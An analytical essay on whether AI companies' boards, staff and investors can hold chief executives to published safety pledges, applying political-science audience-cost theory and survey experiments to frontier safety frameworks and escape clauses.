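# Whether boards, staff and investors can enforce AI companies' public safety commitments

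## Public safety pledges and the insiders who could enforce them

A public safety commitment, or pledge, is a published statement by an AI company that it will or will not do something for safety reasons. The companies that build the most capable AI systems, including OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude) and Google, have issued many pledges since 2018. These range from single sentences to twenty-page documents that set out what the company will do if one of its models becomes able to help a novice make a biological weapon.

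No regulator or court enforces most of AI companies' public safety pledges. If a chief executive decides that a pledge has become too burdensome and breaks, weakens or withdraws it, the people best placed to object are the company's board members, employees and investors. Whether they can penalize the chief executive for doing so also matters to outsiders, because it affects how much outsiders can learn from a pledge. If they know that the chief executive would face serious consequences for going back on it, they have a reason to believe it, but if they know there would be none, they learn only what the company was willing to say at the time.

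### Four kinds of pledge

The most detailed pledges are frontier safety frameworks. In these published policies, a company names the dangerous capabilities it tests its models for and the safeguards each one requires. ("Frontier" models are the most capable of their day.) OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a typical example. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research, with two thresholds in each field, High and Critical. A model reaches High in biology if it gives someone with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. OpenAI pledges not to release such a model until it has safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk. The pledge is much stricter at Critical, where a model could, for example, enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new pathogen. OpenAI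 must then halt further development until it has written a specification for safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. Keeping this pledge could mean stopping work on its best model while rivals continue, although OpenAI also writes the specification that would end the halt.

Companies also sign commitments with governments. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) traces the first big set: seven companies agreed to eight commitments with the Biden White House in July 2023, eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The signatories promised, among other things, to attack their own models to find dangerous behaviour and to protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen organisations made stronger commitments, which AGORA's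 *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces. They promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below thresholds that they would set themselves. They also promised to publish safety frameworks, so a company that publishes one may be fulfilling a pledge to a government.

The newest such pledge is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives of six companies signed on 29 September 2026. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of oversight: controls on the models, an internal team that checks whether the controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives reports from the internal team and the outside evaluator and ensures that the company fixes the problems they find. The accord is not a law, and the president called the approach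 "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The committee requirement explicitly gives directors part of that policing role.

A company can also promise resources. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI announced a new team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves, and said it was dedicating 20% of the computing power it had secured to date to the problem over four years. Only people inside OpenAI could check this, because only they could see who was using the machines. The public eventually heard from insiders, when about half a dozen sources told Fortune (2024) that the team never got the promised share.

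The simplest kind of pledge is a list of uses that a company will refuse. In June 2018 Google named four areas in which it would not design or deploy AI, including weapons whose principal purpose is to injure people and surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. Even this list leaves some decisions to Google's judgment. The first item is technology likely to cause overall harm, but Google said it would proceed despite a material risk of harm if it believed the benefits substantially outweighed the risks.

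### Revision and escape

Most of these pledges are voluntary, meaning that no law required the company to make them and it faces no penalty for dropping them. Wang and colleagues point out that the White House created no mechanism in 2023 to monitor whether the signatories kept their commitments. When Google published its list of uses it would refuse, its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, did not specify how the company would be held accountable for following it, as CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance* noted at the time.

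A company that makes a safety pledge can usually rewrite it. Anthropic describes its frontier safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (RSP, 2026), as voluntary and as "a living document". OpenAI uses the same phrase for its own framework. The Seoul signatories reserved the right to change their approaches, provided they explained the changes publicly. Anthropic has revised the RSP often, and the changelog lists nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them from 2026.

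Not all of those versions were retreats. The April 2026 revision strengthened outside scrutiny by giving a body of independent trustees the right to approve the external reviewers of Anthropic's risk reports. A revision in February 2026 had removed the company's promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Someone has to compare the old and new texts to judge whether a revision strengthens or weakens the commitments, and that judgment is often open to dispute.

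In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework after determining that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached a critical level of cyber capability (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). OpenAI had warned in the 2025 version that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical, so the rewrite alone doesn't show that the company broke its word, even if the timing looks suspicious. An employee making that accusation would have to show that the new rules were weaker than the old ones, which is harder than showing that they had changed.

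An escape clause is narrower than a general right to revise. It is wording in the pledge itself that lets the company drop or loosen a requirement under stated conditions, most often when a rival moves ahead. In OpenAI's case the condition is that another developer has released a system with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower its own requirements in that field, provided that it

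- has rigorously confirmed that the rival did this,
- judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm,
- publicly acknowledges the change, and
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

In the blog post that introduced the framework, OpenAI wrote that "we may adjust our requirements". Fortune (2025) reported that the line drew immediate criticism.

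Anthropic's strictest commitments apply only in certain competitive situations. If Anthropic has what its policy defines as a highly capable model, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. This obligation lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. The company acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell whether a given situation has arisen and will have to use its judgment.

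Anthropic makes a serious argument for escape clauses like these. It says that if one careful developer stopped while the others went on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world might end up less safe than if nobody had stopped. Even if that is right, the clauses make it harder for insiders to hold a company to its pledge. When a pledge is unconditional, an insider can simply compare it with the company's conduct. With an escape clause, the insider has to argue about how dangerous a competitor's product is, against a leader who says that the conditions are met and the pledge is therefore intact. Well-drafted conditions partly solve this problem. For example, OpenAI would breach its own escape clause if it loosened its safeguards without saying so, and nobody would need to assess a rival's model to see the breach. Much also depends on who decides whether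 the conditions are met. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, the chief executive or someone the chief executive picks makes that decision, and the board can reverse it.

### The people inside

An internal audience is a group of people, inside a company or among its owners, who can observe and penalize its leader. The three that matter at AI companies are the board (with any trustees who oversee it), the staff and the investors.

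Directors have the most direct powers of enforcement. A board can dismiss the chief executive or block a decision, such as the release of a model or a change to a safety framework. Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and can elect a majority of its board. Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the board approves every change to the policy after consulting the trust. How far such powers reach in practice depends on charters, share classes and company law, which differ a good deal between companies.

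Employees cannot give a chief executive orders, but they can resign, refuse to work on a particular project, or dissent publicly by signing an open letter or talking to reporters. These actions have more force when many employees take part and when those employees are hard to replace. Google's list of refused uses came out of such a campaign. Kelleher (2018), in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*, recounts that thousands of employees petitioned Pichai in April 2018 to cancel Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage, and that dozens resigned the following month. Google published its principles in June, days after confirming that it would not renew the contract. Those employees were pressing for a new pledge, but employees can use the same tools to hold a leader to an existing one.

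Investors can sue or decline to put in more money. Withholding money should be a serious threat to companies that need as much capital as AI developers do, but investors could use it to oppose safety commitments as well as to enforce them. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* discusses a 2024 argument by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht that those who finance billion-dollar training runs will not tolerate safety commitments that interfere with returns. If that is right, an investor is more likely to punish a leader for keeping an expensive pledge than for abandoning it.

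None of these groups can punish a breach it doesn't know about. Insiders can see more than the public, but their access is uneven. OpenAI's employees may ask for a summary of a model's test results, with limits for sensitive material. Anthropic shares its unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees. Until July 2026 its policy was to share them with all staff who held regular clearance; the others now get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic's staff can also report suspected breaches of the RSP anonymously. The board receives a quarterly account of those reports, but the directors decide what, if anything, to do about them.

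### What counts as enforcing a pledge

Insiders enforce a pledge when they penalize the leader for retreating from it, or when the leader keeps it to avoid a penalty. Political scientists call this penalty an audience cost and have developed theories about when it arises.

The definition excludes several things that resemble enforcement. A chief executive who keeps a promise because she believes in it has not been made to keep it, and her successor may not share that belief. Employees who complain have not enforced anything if the leader loses nothing as a result. Suppose that ten safety researchers resign over a broken promise and the company fills their posts within a month. The researchers have given up their jobs, but the leader has lost almost nothing. The leader loses more if their departure delays a product or prompts many others to resign. The leader must also suffer the loss for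 retreating from the commitment. A board that dismisses a leader over an unrelated dispute has shown that it can dismiss leaders, but not that it will do so over safety.

However, insiders can enforce a pledge without reversing a leader's retreat from it. The leader may accept the punishment and keep the new policy. In that case the pledge was not binding, but it was still informative, because a leader who expects to be punished will not retreat for trivial gains.

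Insider enforcement leaves very little trace when it is most effective. If a leader considers dropping a pledge but keeps it because of how the board or research staff would react, outsiders see the same thing as if the leader had never considered dropping it. Counting only the cases where insiders punished a leader for abandoning a pledge therefore misses some of their influence. But a kept pledge is not enough to show that influence, because there must also be some sign that the leader was tempted to drop the pledge and kept it because of the expected reaction.

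Regulators, courts and customers can also punish companies, but they matter here only where they give insiders leverage. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act were written to make frontier developers publish safety frameworks and follow them, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI puts similar duties on companies that sign it. Gallagher objects that these rules leave the substance of the frameworks to the companies, and that SB 53 caps its penalty at $1 million per violation. She says Anthropic wrote a separate, thinner document to satisfy SB 53 and left its detailed promises in the voluntary RSP. OpenAI likewise keeps its *Frontier Governance Framework* alongside the Preparedness Framework, which it says covers situations where its practices go beyond what the law requires. The most demanding promises may therefore fall outside these laws. Where a legal duty does apply,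 an employee or director who objects to backing away from a commitment can say that the company is exposing itself to liability, which a chief executive will find harder to dismiss than a disagreement about risk.

We therefore need to know whether each group can punish a retreat from a safety commitment, and whether it would. A junior researcher may be outraged by a retreat but have no way to punish the person responsible, while a board with all the power it needs may think the retreat was sensible. At Anthropic, for example, the board must approve any change to the RSP, so if the company retreats by openly changing the policy, the directors who could otherwise punish the retreat will already have agreed to it.

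## The theory of audience costs, applied to a company leader

Political scientists first used audience costs to explain how governments in a crisis learn which threats to believe. Suppose two governments claim the same territory and each announces that it will fight. If the announcement carries no risk, a government that would give way has as much reason to make it as one that wouldn't. *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon, 1994) argues that a public threat does carry a risk if people at home will punish a leader who makes it and then backs down.

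He modelled a crisis as a war of attrition. At every moment each leader can attack, back down or escalate, and a leader who backs down incurs an audience cost that rises as the public confrontation goes on. Leaders who don't want to fight are better off backing down early, so a leader who is still escalating late in the crisis has given the other side good evidence of being willing to fight. In the model, the observable balance of military strength has no direct effect on who backs down once the crisis has begun. That depends on the leaders' domestic audiences, and the leader who would suffer more at home is less likely to back down.

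A chief executive who publishes a safety pledge is in a similar position, since publishing it takes almost no money or effort. But one part of the model transfers badly, because the audience costs of backing down rise in a crisis as the whole country watches, whereas few people may read a safety framework before it becomes inconvenient.

The audience can be a small group of insiders, much like a company's board, rather than an electorate. Fearon's own examples included kings, rival ministers, Senate committees and politburos. He still expected democracies to have the advantage, reasoning that elected leaders cannot control whether voters punish them, while dictators have more say over how long they stay in office.

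### Tying hands and sinking costs

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways a leader can make an intention believable. He can tie his hands by arranging to face a penalty later if he fails to follow through, or he can sink costs by spending money now that he can't recover, for example on a troop movement. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, points out that scholars had often confused the two, though tying hands creates a commitment and sinking costs sends a signal.

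Suppose an AI company's chief executive spends $50 million on a laboratory for testing dangerous capabilities. The spending is some evidence that she cares about safety, because a leader who didn't care would probably have spent the money elsewhere. But it gives her no reason to act on the test results next year, because the money is gone whether or not she does. If she instead gives an independent board the power to dismiss her for ignoring test results, she spends nothing and has a reason to act on them.

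In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying hands than by sinking costs, even though tying hands creates a greater risk of war at the outset. A leader who means to follow through never incurs the penalty for backing down, but the risk of war rises because a leader with tied hands finds it harder to back out. A company leader would face a milder version of this problem if new evidence made a pledge pointless and the leader still had to keep it. An escape clause reduces that danger but also weakens the commitment.

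The model also has a result that seems unrealistic, which is that leaders never bluff. Nobody creates or pays the costs and then fails to act when challenged. Fearon himself called it a puzzle that real cases don't always fit this result. Part of the explanation may be that most real signals mix the two kinds of cost. *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* models troop movements as both costing money and changing what the leader will want to do later, and in its model leaders can bluff.

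### Quek's four mechanisms

Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, noticed that Fearon's two types of cost differ in both timing and conditions. The sender bears sunk costs when sending the signal, whatever happens next, but bears tied-hands costs later, and only if they break the promise. Treating timing and conditions separately gives four possible types of cost.

| | The sender pays regardless | The amount depends on whether the sender follows through |
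|---|---|---|
| Paid at the time of the signal | Sunk costs | Reducible costs |
| Paid later | Instalment costs | Tied-hands costs |

Instalment costs are fixed costs that fall in the future. Quek's example is an American nuclear base in an allied country. Building the base is a sunk cost, and guarding and staffing it each year is an instalment cost. He puts the upkeep of one such base at roughly $260 million a year. Reducible costs are paid up front, but the sender can offset them later by keeping the promise. A company would incur one if it paid a large deposit to an outside body and got the money back only after an auditor confirmed that it had kept its pledge.

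Some instalments are unavoidable, for instance when dismantling something would cost more than maintaining it. The sender can stop paying others, and Quek argues that these may need a tied-hands mechanism to support them. OpenAI's promise of computing power for its Superalignment team is of this avoidable kind. Nothing in the promise itself would stop the company from cutting off the supply in the second year, so its credibility depended on whether somebody would punish the company for doing so. In Quek's experiments, all four mechanisms improved credibility when the cost was high, but only reducible costs did so when it was low.

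### How CSET applied the mechanisms to AI companies

*Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applies these four mechanisms to AI policy. It classes public commitments to test and evaluate AI models as tying hands, and large investments in testing facilities as sunk costs. Its examples of instalment costs include ongoing verification of AI systems and accounting for how data centres use AI chips. Its reducible costs include investment in more interpretable models, whose inner workings are easier to follow.

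The list is useful, but CSET's definition of a costly signal is too narrow to cover it. The definition covers statements or actions for which the sender would be penalized if it backed down. That describes tying hands, but not building a testing facility, which a company has paid for whether or not it backs down. The tying-hands entry is also incomplete, because a public commitment to test models ties a company's hands only if an audience would punish it for skipping the tests. Outsiders need to find out whether such an audience exists.

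The report's best-known passage compares OpenAI with Anthropic. In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4 with a system card, a document describing the model's risks and the company's tests. Researchers who studied those risks received the card well. CSET judged it less successful as a broader signal of commitment to safety, because OpenAI had released ChatGPT four months earlier without comparable published testing. OpenAI had meant ChatGPT to be an inconspicuous research preview, built on a model already in wide use, but its success appeared to set off frantic corner-cutting elsewhere in the industry. Anthropic held back its chatbot Claude until another company had released something similarly capable. The report counted the revenue Anthropic gave up as an instalment cost and said that the delay had made the company's safety commitments more credible. Helen Toner, who co-wrote the report, sat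 on OpenAI's board at the time, and the comparison led to a quarrel there.

The comparison is partly fair, because forgone revenue is a real cost and a leader indifferent to safety would have been less likely to accept it. Calling it an instalment is more doubtful. The delay ended when Claude went on sale, and by then most of the company's loss was sunk. A sunk cost does nothing to hold a company to the same course later. *What could be more topical on the EAF* summarises a critic's case that Anthropic's leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that they would release only "second-best" models, then released Claude 3 Opus and other frontier systems. Even if the critic is right about this history, the 2023 delay could have been sincere. It was evidence of what Anthropic's leaders wanted that year, but it did not stop them from changing their minds the following year.

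Toner drew a related distinction when OpenAI paused some of its training in August 2026. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that she called the pause a positive sign and said what mattered was whether AI companies gave themselves enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, either by choice or because they had to. Costs a leader has already incurred are evidence about the choices that leader wants to make, whereas an audience cost can force a leader to take the time.

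### Small elites that can remove a leader

The closest political model for a company is an autocracy in which a few senior people can remove the leader, because a chief executive does not answer to an electorate. *Autocratic Audience Costs* (Weeks 2008) argues that most dictators depend on such people and can therefore generate audience costs too. In its analysis of military disputes, democracies had no significant signalling advantage over most types of autocracy. The exceptions included personalist regimes, in which the leader controls the security services and hands out the important jobs.

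Weeks sets three conditions for audience costs. Insiders must have the means and the incentive to act together against the leader. They must think worse of a leader who makes a threat and backs down than of one who gives way without making a threat. Outsiders must be able to see that the leader is at risk.

She compares the problem of acting together to a stag hunt, a game in which two hunters can catch a stag only if both go after it, while either can catch a rabbit alone. Each would rather have the stag, but a hunter who goes after it alone goes hungry. Similarly, a director who calls for the chief executive's dismissal gets what he wants if a majority joins him, and makes a powerful enemy if it doesn't. People who can talk freely can easily solve this by telling each other what they intend. It becomes hard when the leader can find out who is complaining and punish them, because people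 then pretend to be loyal and nobody can tell how many others are pretending.

Soviet officials solved this problem when they removed Nikita Khrushchev in 1964. They acted only after they had won over the secret police and majorities in the party's leading bodies, and Khrushchev had no police force of his own that might have warned him. Nearly all the top officials kept their posts afterwards. Weeks thinks this job security matters as much as secrecy, because people won't remove a leader if they expect to lose their own positions too. She contrasts these officials with the ministers of Emperor Haile Selassie of Ethiopia, who had been little known before he appointed them and stood to lose everything if he fell.

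Similar differences exist within companies. Directors whom the chief executive recruited, and who have no other standing in the field, resemble Selassie's ministers, while directors appointed by somebody else are more like the Soviet officials. Employees who hold shares may want to keep a leader they no longer trust if they think removing him would sharply lower the share price. But an engineer whom a rival would readily hire has less to fear from speaking up than the Soviet officials did, and she can resign without waiting for a majority. Staff therefore face a less severe stag hunt than the people Weeks studied, at least where their skills are scarce.

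Weeks leaves the leader's use of rewards out of her analysis, partly because buying people off is itself costly for a leader who has angered them. By the same reasoning, a chief executive who breaks a pledge incurs an audience cost if he then has to offer large pay rises to stop researchers leaving, even if nobody leaves.

Weeks's point about visibility is less reassuring for AI companies. Outsiders need to know that insiders could remove the leader, though not what insiders think of any given policy, and they learn this by watching how a stable system has behaved. Weeks expects countries with new institutions to have trouble making credible threats, because nobody yet knows whether people will follow the official rules, and she treats a regime as new for its first three years. The board committees that the White House Accord asked for in September 2026 would start with the same problem,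 since outsiders would have to guess whether a committee would obstruct a chief executive until it had done so.

The theory also assumes that insiders know when a leader fails to follow through. If a head of government threatens war and then doesn't go to war, everyone in the ruling circle knows. But a company can break a safety pledge without most of its own staff finding out, for example by running fewer tests than it promised.

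### When a leader keeps a pledge

We can put the argument so far into one line. A leader who cares only about the consequences keeps a pledge when

p × a > k

where k is the cost of keeping it, such as revenue lost to a delay, a is what the leader loses if insiders punish a retreat, and p is the chance that they will. The product p × a is the expected audience cost.

Insiders punish a retreat only if they notice it, object to it and act together, so p is the product of the chances of these three steps. An example with invented numbers shows how much this can weaken the threat. Let a be 100 and k be 10, so that punishment would hurt the leader ten times as much as keeping the pledge. If the chance that insiders notice is 0.8, the chance that they then object is 0.5, and the chance that they then act together is 0.2, p is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.08 and the expected audience cost is 8. That is less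 than 10, so the leader retreats. If the chance of acting together rises to 0.3, p becomes 0.12 and the expected cost 12, so the leader keeps the pledge.

The leader in this example complies even though insiders would still fail to punish a retreat 88 times in 100. So insiders can have an effect without being reliable enforcers, provided that the punishment would be severe. But it matters which step they improve. Adding 0.1 to the chance of acting together raised the expected cost from 8 to 12. Adding 0.1 to the chance of noticing, from 0.8 to 0.9, would have raised it only to 9, and the leader would still have retreated. Publishing more information about a company's conduct therefore achieves little if its staff already know about it and have no way to organise.

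The leader decides based on his own estimates of these probabilities, which may be wrong. He will break a pledge if he mistakenly believes that the board is loyal, then be surprised by its response, and he will keep a pledge he could have dropped safely if he overestimates the board's resolve. The cost of keeping the pledge also changes over time. If a rival's progress raised k from 10 to 15, an expected audience cost of 12 would no longer be enough to make the leader keep the pledge, even if nothing about the insiders had changed.

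### When a pledge is informative

Whether outsiders learn anything from a leader's pledge depends on which leaders would be willing to make it. This is a separate question from whether she will keep it.

Suppose there are two kinds of chief executive, and outsiders can't tell them apart. Half the time, the pledge is put to the test, meaning that the chief executive must either break it or take a loss by keeping it. A careful one would lose only 5 by keeping it, perhaps because she had planned to go slowly anyway, while a hurried one would lose 10. Both gain 3 from making the pledge, in goodwill from governments or easier recruitment. These numbers are also invented.

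| Expected audience cost of a retreat | Leader | What she does if tested | What she expects to gain by pledging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Careful | Keeps the pledge, losing 5 | 3 − ½ × 5 = 0.5 |
| 8 | Hurried | Retreats, losing 8 | 3 − ½ × 8 = −1 |
| 4 | Careful | Retreats, losing 4 | 3 − ½ × 4 = 1 |
| 4 | Hurried | Retreats, losing 4 | 3 − ½ × 4 = 1 |

If the expected audience cost is 8, only the careful leader makes the pledge, so an outsider who sees it can conclude that the leader is careful and will keep her word. If the expected audience cost is 4, both leaders make the pledge and both abandon it when tested, so the outsider learns nothing from it. The careful leader is as careful as before, but she now abandons the pledge because she would lose more by keeping it.

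In the narrow range of audience costs between 5 and 6, both leaders make the pledge but only the careful one keeps it. At 5.5, for instance, the hurried leader expects to gain 3 − 2.75 = 0.25 by pledging and then retreating. Outsiders therefore can't tell the two leaders apart until the first real test.

Larger rewards for pledging make pledges less informative. If governments valued safety commitments more, so that making one was worth 5 instead of 3, the hurried leader would expect to gain 1 by pledging even at an audience cost of 8, and pledging would no longer distinguish the two leaders. A less likely test has the same effect. If the test came up only a quarter of the time, and the reward was still 3, the hurried leader would expect to gain 3 − 2 = 1. This is a reason to discount promises about capabilities that looked remote when the company made them. Most of the 2023 pledges about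 highly dangerous models were of this kind, and any company risked little by making them.

The example assumes that the benefit of 3 is fixed, which favors the hurried leader. If outsiders realized that everyone was pledging and nobody would keep the pledge, they should stop rewarding pledges. In practice they may be slow to realize this, because several years can pass between a pledge and its first test.

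### Audiences that gain from the retreat

All of this assumes that insiders might want to punish a retreat, but they may have little reason to if it makes them richer. Investors and employees with shares gain when an AI company releases a profitable model early. Patell and Guest (2026) raise the same difficulty in *Demonstrating Restraint*, which studies how the United States could credibly promise not to use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival. They doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, particularly if the United States seemed to benefit.

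One reply, from Weeks, is that a leader caught bluffing damages the country's ability to bargain in future, so the people around him may want to replace him to restore its credibility, even if they agreed with the decision to back down. Similarly, a board might be glad that the company had released a model and still dismiss the chief executive for breaking the company's word to do it, because the company will need governments and customers to believe its next promise. A failed bluff may also be taken as a sign of incompetence. A chief executive who made a promise that the company could not keep has shown poor judgment, whatever one thinks of the promise.

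Another reply concerns how people choose and control their leaders over the long run. *Accountability of politicians in international crises and the nature of audience cost* argues that the way citizens reward and punish leaders need not follow directly from their preferences about war and peace. Citizens may get better leadership by sticking to a rule, even if it sometimes means punishing a decision they liked. Directors could similarly reason that a chief executive who misleads the public will eventually mislead the board, and that they should remove such executives when they find them.

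These replies make it possible, but not likely, that an audience would punish a retreat it gains from. The reputational argument holds only if insiders value the company's credibility more than what they gain from the retreat, and it weakens if rivals have dropped similar promises and nobody seems to mind. The argument about honesty can even support the opposite conclusion, since an investor might take a broken safety pledge as proof that the chief executive puts returns first, and be keener to keep him. The replies also apply poorly to cases like Anthropic's, where the directors have already voted for the change.

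Some insiders would object to a release because it is dangerous, whether or not the company had made a promise, and they don't face this difficulty. But their anger is only partly an audience cost. If a researcher would have resigned over the release anyway, the pledge gave the leader no extra reason for caution. The pledge can add opposition from people who would have tolerated the release if the company had never promised anything.

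### Promises of restraint

A leader in Fearon's crisis model threatens to fight, whereas an AI company's safety pledge usually promises restraint. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, studies this difference in relations between states. A government bargaining over a disputed asset wants to seem more determined than it is, while a government offering reassurance wants to persuade others that its goals are compatible with theirs, even if they aren't. Yoder argues that reassurance is systematically harder to make credible, though not impossible, and his reasons apply fairly well to companies.

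Growing power makes a state's threats more believable, because a stronger state will be more willing to fight, but it makes the state's reassurances less believable. A state may behave well only because it is weak, so its good behaviour today is poor evidence of what it will do once it is strong. Similarly, an AI company that makes a pledge while its models are mediocre gives up very little. The temptation to break the pledge comes later, when the company has a model that could earn billions or put it ahead of every rival. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem and warn that the gains from breaking a promise could outweigh audience costs of any ordinary size.

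They also describe a "type shift problem." The people in charge change, and so do their aims, especially as great power comes within reach. The standard models, however, assume that a leader's aims stay fixed, so that evidence about them remains reliable. A company's internal audience can change as well. If a firm grows from 200 employees to 5,000, most of its staff may have joined after the pledge and for other reasons.

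Sincere actors also tend to give something up when they reassure others. A government that disarms to show its good intentions leaves itself exposed even if it is sincere, whereas one that means to fight loses nothing by threatening to. Yoder notes that honest governments may avoid such gestures, which makes it easier for dishonest governments to pass as honest. The careful chief executive in the table faced the same problem because keeping the pledge cost her 5. If it had cost her 7, she would have expected to lose 0.5 by pledging, even with an audience cost of 8, and would have stayed silent like the hurried leader. A company's refusal to make a pledge is therefore weak evidence that its leader is reckless.

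The last difficulty is working out why a company behaved well. *The Deferral Trap* recounts that in April 2026 Anthropic published a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which it had decided not to release to the public because the model could carry out cyberattacks. The company gave selected partners access so that they could strengthen their defences first. Its explanation is plausible, and it gave a lot of detail. But a company might also hold back a model because it is short of computing power or likes the publicity, and it would have every reason to say that its motive was safety. States face the same suspicion. Yoder observes that a government whose goals are incompatible with those of other states will want them to think that its cooperative acts concern the issues they value most.

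A pledge can still be worth something even if it isn't certain to be kept. Patell and Guest point out that an adversary unsure of American intentions may need only a modest increase in confidence to refrain from a preventive attack. Likewise, a government deciding how closely to supervise an AI company could reasonably give some weight to a pledge that the company would probably keep.

### Six conditions to test

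Insiders can punish a leader for retreating from a safety pledge only if six conditions hold. These conditions determine the terms of the formula. Because the terms are multiplied together, the expected audience cost is zero if any condition fails completely.

- Visibility: insiders find out about the retreat. For the pledge to be informative, outsiders must also be able to see that these insiders could punish the leader.
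- Concern: enough insiders think worse of the leader for breaking the pledge than they would have if the company had never made it.
- Power: they can do something that hurts, such as dismissing the leader, stopping work that the company can't do without them, or withholding money it needs.
- Coordination: each of them can expect enough others to join in, and the leader can't pick off the first few who speak up.
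- A leader who minds the sanction: dismissal is a weak threat to someone who could raise money for a rival company within a week, and resignations are a weak threat to someone who wanted those people gone.
- No accepted excuse: the insiders reject the leader's explanation for the retreat. An escape clause may supply one that satisfies even people who care a great deal about the pledge.

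## Experiments and historical studies of audiences and broken promises

Most of the research on whether audiences punish broken promises is about voters and presidents, not employees and chief executives. Studying what happened to leaders who went back on their word misses leaders who kept it for fear of punishment. Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, avoided this problem by asking people to judge invented presidents.

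### Empty threats in surveys

Tomz surveyed more than a thousand American adults, who read about a country that had sent its army to take over a neighbour. In one version, the president said the United States would stay out, and it did. In the other, he said American forces would push the invaders back if the attack continued, but he sent nobody. The two versions differed only in what the president said. About half of those who read about the empty threat disapproved of the president, compared with about a third of those who read that he had stayed out from the start. Tomz estimated the audience cost as the difference, 16 percentage points.

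The audience cost was larger when the president had escalated further before backing down, and among politically active respondents. When Tomz asked people why they disapproved, they tended to mention the president's inconsistency, the damage to his credibility and his general incompetence. *Audience Costs Among the British Public* reports a similar experiment with 2,235 people in Britain. There were audience costs there too, but their size varied with the type of crisis, sometimes substantially.

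These results make it plausible that people inside an AI company would think worse of a leader who broke a pledge. Tomz's politically active respondents probably most resemble directors and research staff, who follow the company's affairs closely. But Tomz told all his respondents exactly what the president had promised and what he then did. Snyder and Borghard (2011) object in *The Cost of Empty Threats* that this makes the broken threat more noticeable than news coverage might. An engineer who never reads the company's safety framework is less able to notice a broken pledge than any of Tomz's respondents were.

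Respondents could also disapprove without giving anything up, while a researcher who resigns loses a salary and perhaps shares. Experiments like this one therefore measure whether people object to a retreat once they know about it, but not whether they would act together to punish the leader. Group size also matters, because one director on a small board may have the deciding vote, whereas one voter among millions hardly affects whether a president stays in office.

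Even a large audience cost might not change what a leader does. In *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, Trager points out that Tomz did not compare the approval a leader loses by backing down with the approval lost by going to war. A president who would lose 16 points by backing down and 25 by fighting an unpopular war has a good political reason to back down. Trager used two large survey experiments to measure approval after every outcome of a crisis, including war. At an AI company, the equivalent would be to compare anger over a broken pledge with anger over keeping it, for example from investors who had watched a rival release its model first.

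### Inconsistency and the policy itself

People might dislike the president in Tomz's experiment because he threatened war, because he didn't follow through, or both. Kertzer and Brutger (2016), in *Decomposing Audience Costs*, distinguish the penalty for the threat, which they call a belligerence cost, from the penalty for inconsistency.

A third group of respondents, who read about a president who makes the threat and carries it out, can help separate the penalty for making a threat from the penalty for backing down. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% approve of a president who stays out, 52% of one who threatens and fights, and 44% of one who threatens and backs down. A study with only the first and last groups would report an audience cost of 16 points. But the president who kept his word also lost 8 points, so at most the other 8 are a penalty for breaking it. The separation isn't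 perfect, because the third group may dislike the fighting as well as the threat.

Kertzer and Brutger concluded that earlier experiments may have overestimated how much people care about inconsistency. They also found that people's reasons for punishment differ, with hawks tending to object to the inconsistency and doves to the threat.

The corporate counterpart of a belligerence cost is the support a chief executive loses by making a safety pledge at all, for example among investors who see a promise to pause development as a needless handicap. In the survey experiment *Trade Rage*, Americans punished a president for threatening tariffs but generally supported backing down. A retreat can evidently improve a leader's standing if the audience disliked the promise.

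The same distinction makes events at AI companies hard to interpret. When researchers protest a release that broke a pledge, some of them would have protested anyway, and we can almost never observe how they would have reacted if the company had promised nothing. Real cases therefore tend to make audience costs look larger than they are.

Chaudoin (2014), in *Promises or Policies?*, tested whether a promise matters to people who have already made up their minds about the policy. He asked Americans about trade restrictions and told some that these would violate an international agreement. People without strong opinions on trade reacted badly to the violation, but it made little difference to those with strong opinions, who mostly judged the restrictions by their existing views.

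Chaudoin's result suggests that a pledge mainly influences people without strong opinions on the issue. This is discouraging for safety pledges, because many of the people best able to enforce them have strong opinions about AI risk. At an AI company, the people without strong opinions could include engineers and sales staff who have no settled view about biological weapons but dislike working for a firm that breaks its word. They may outnumber the safety researchers, though each of them is probably easier to replace.

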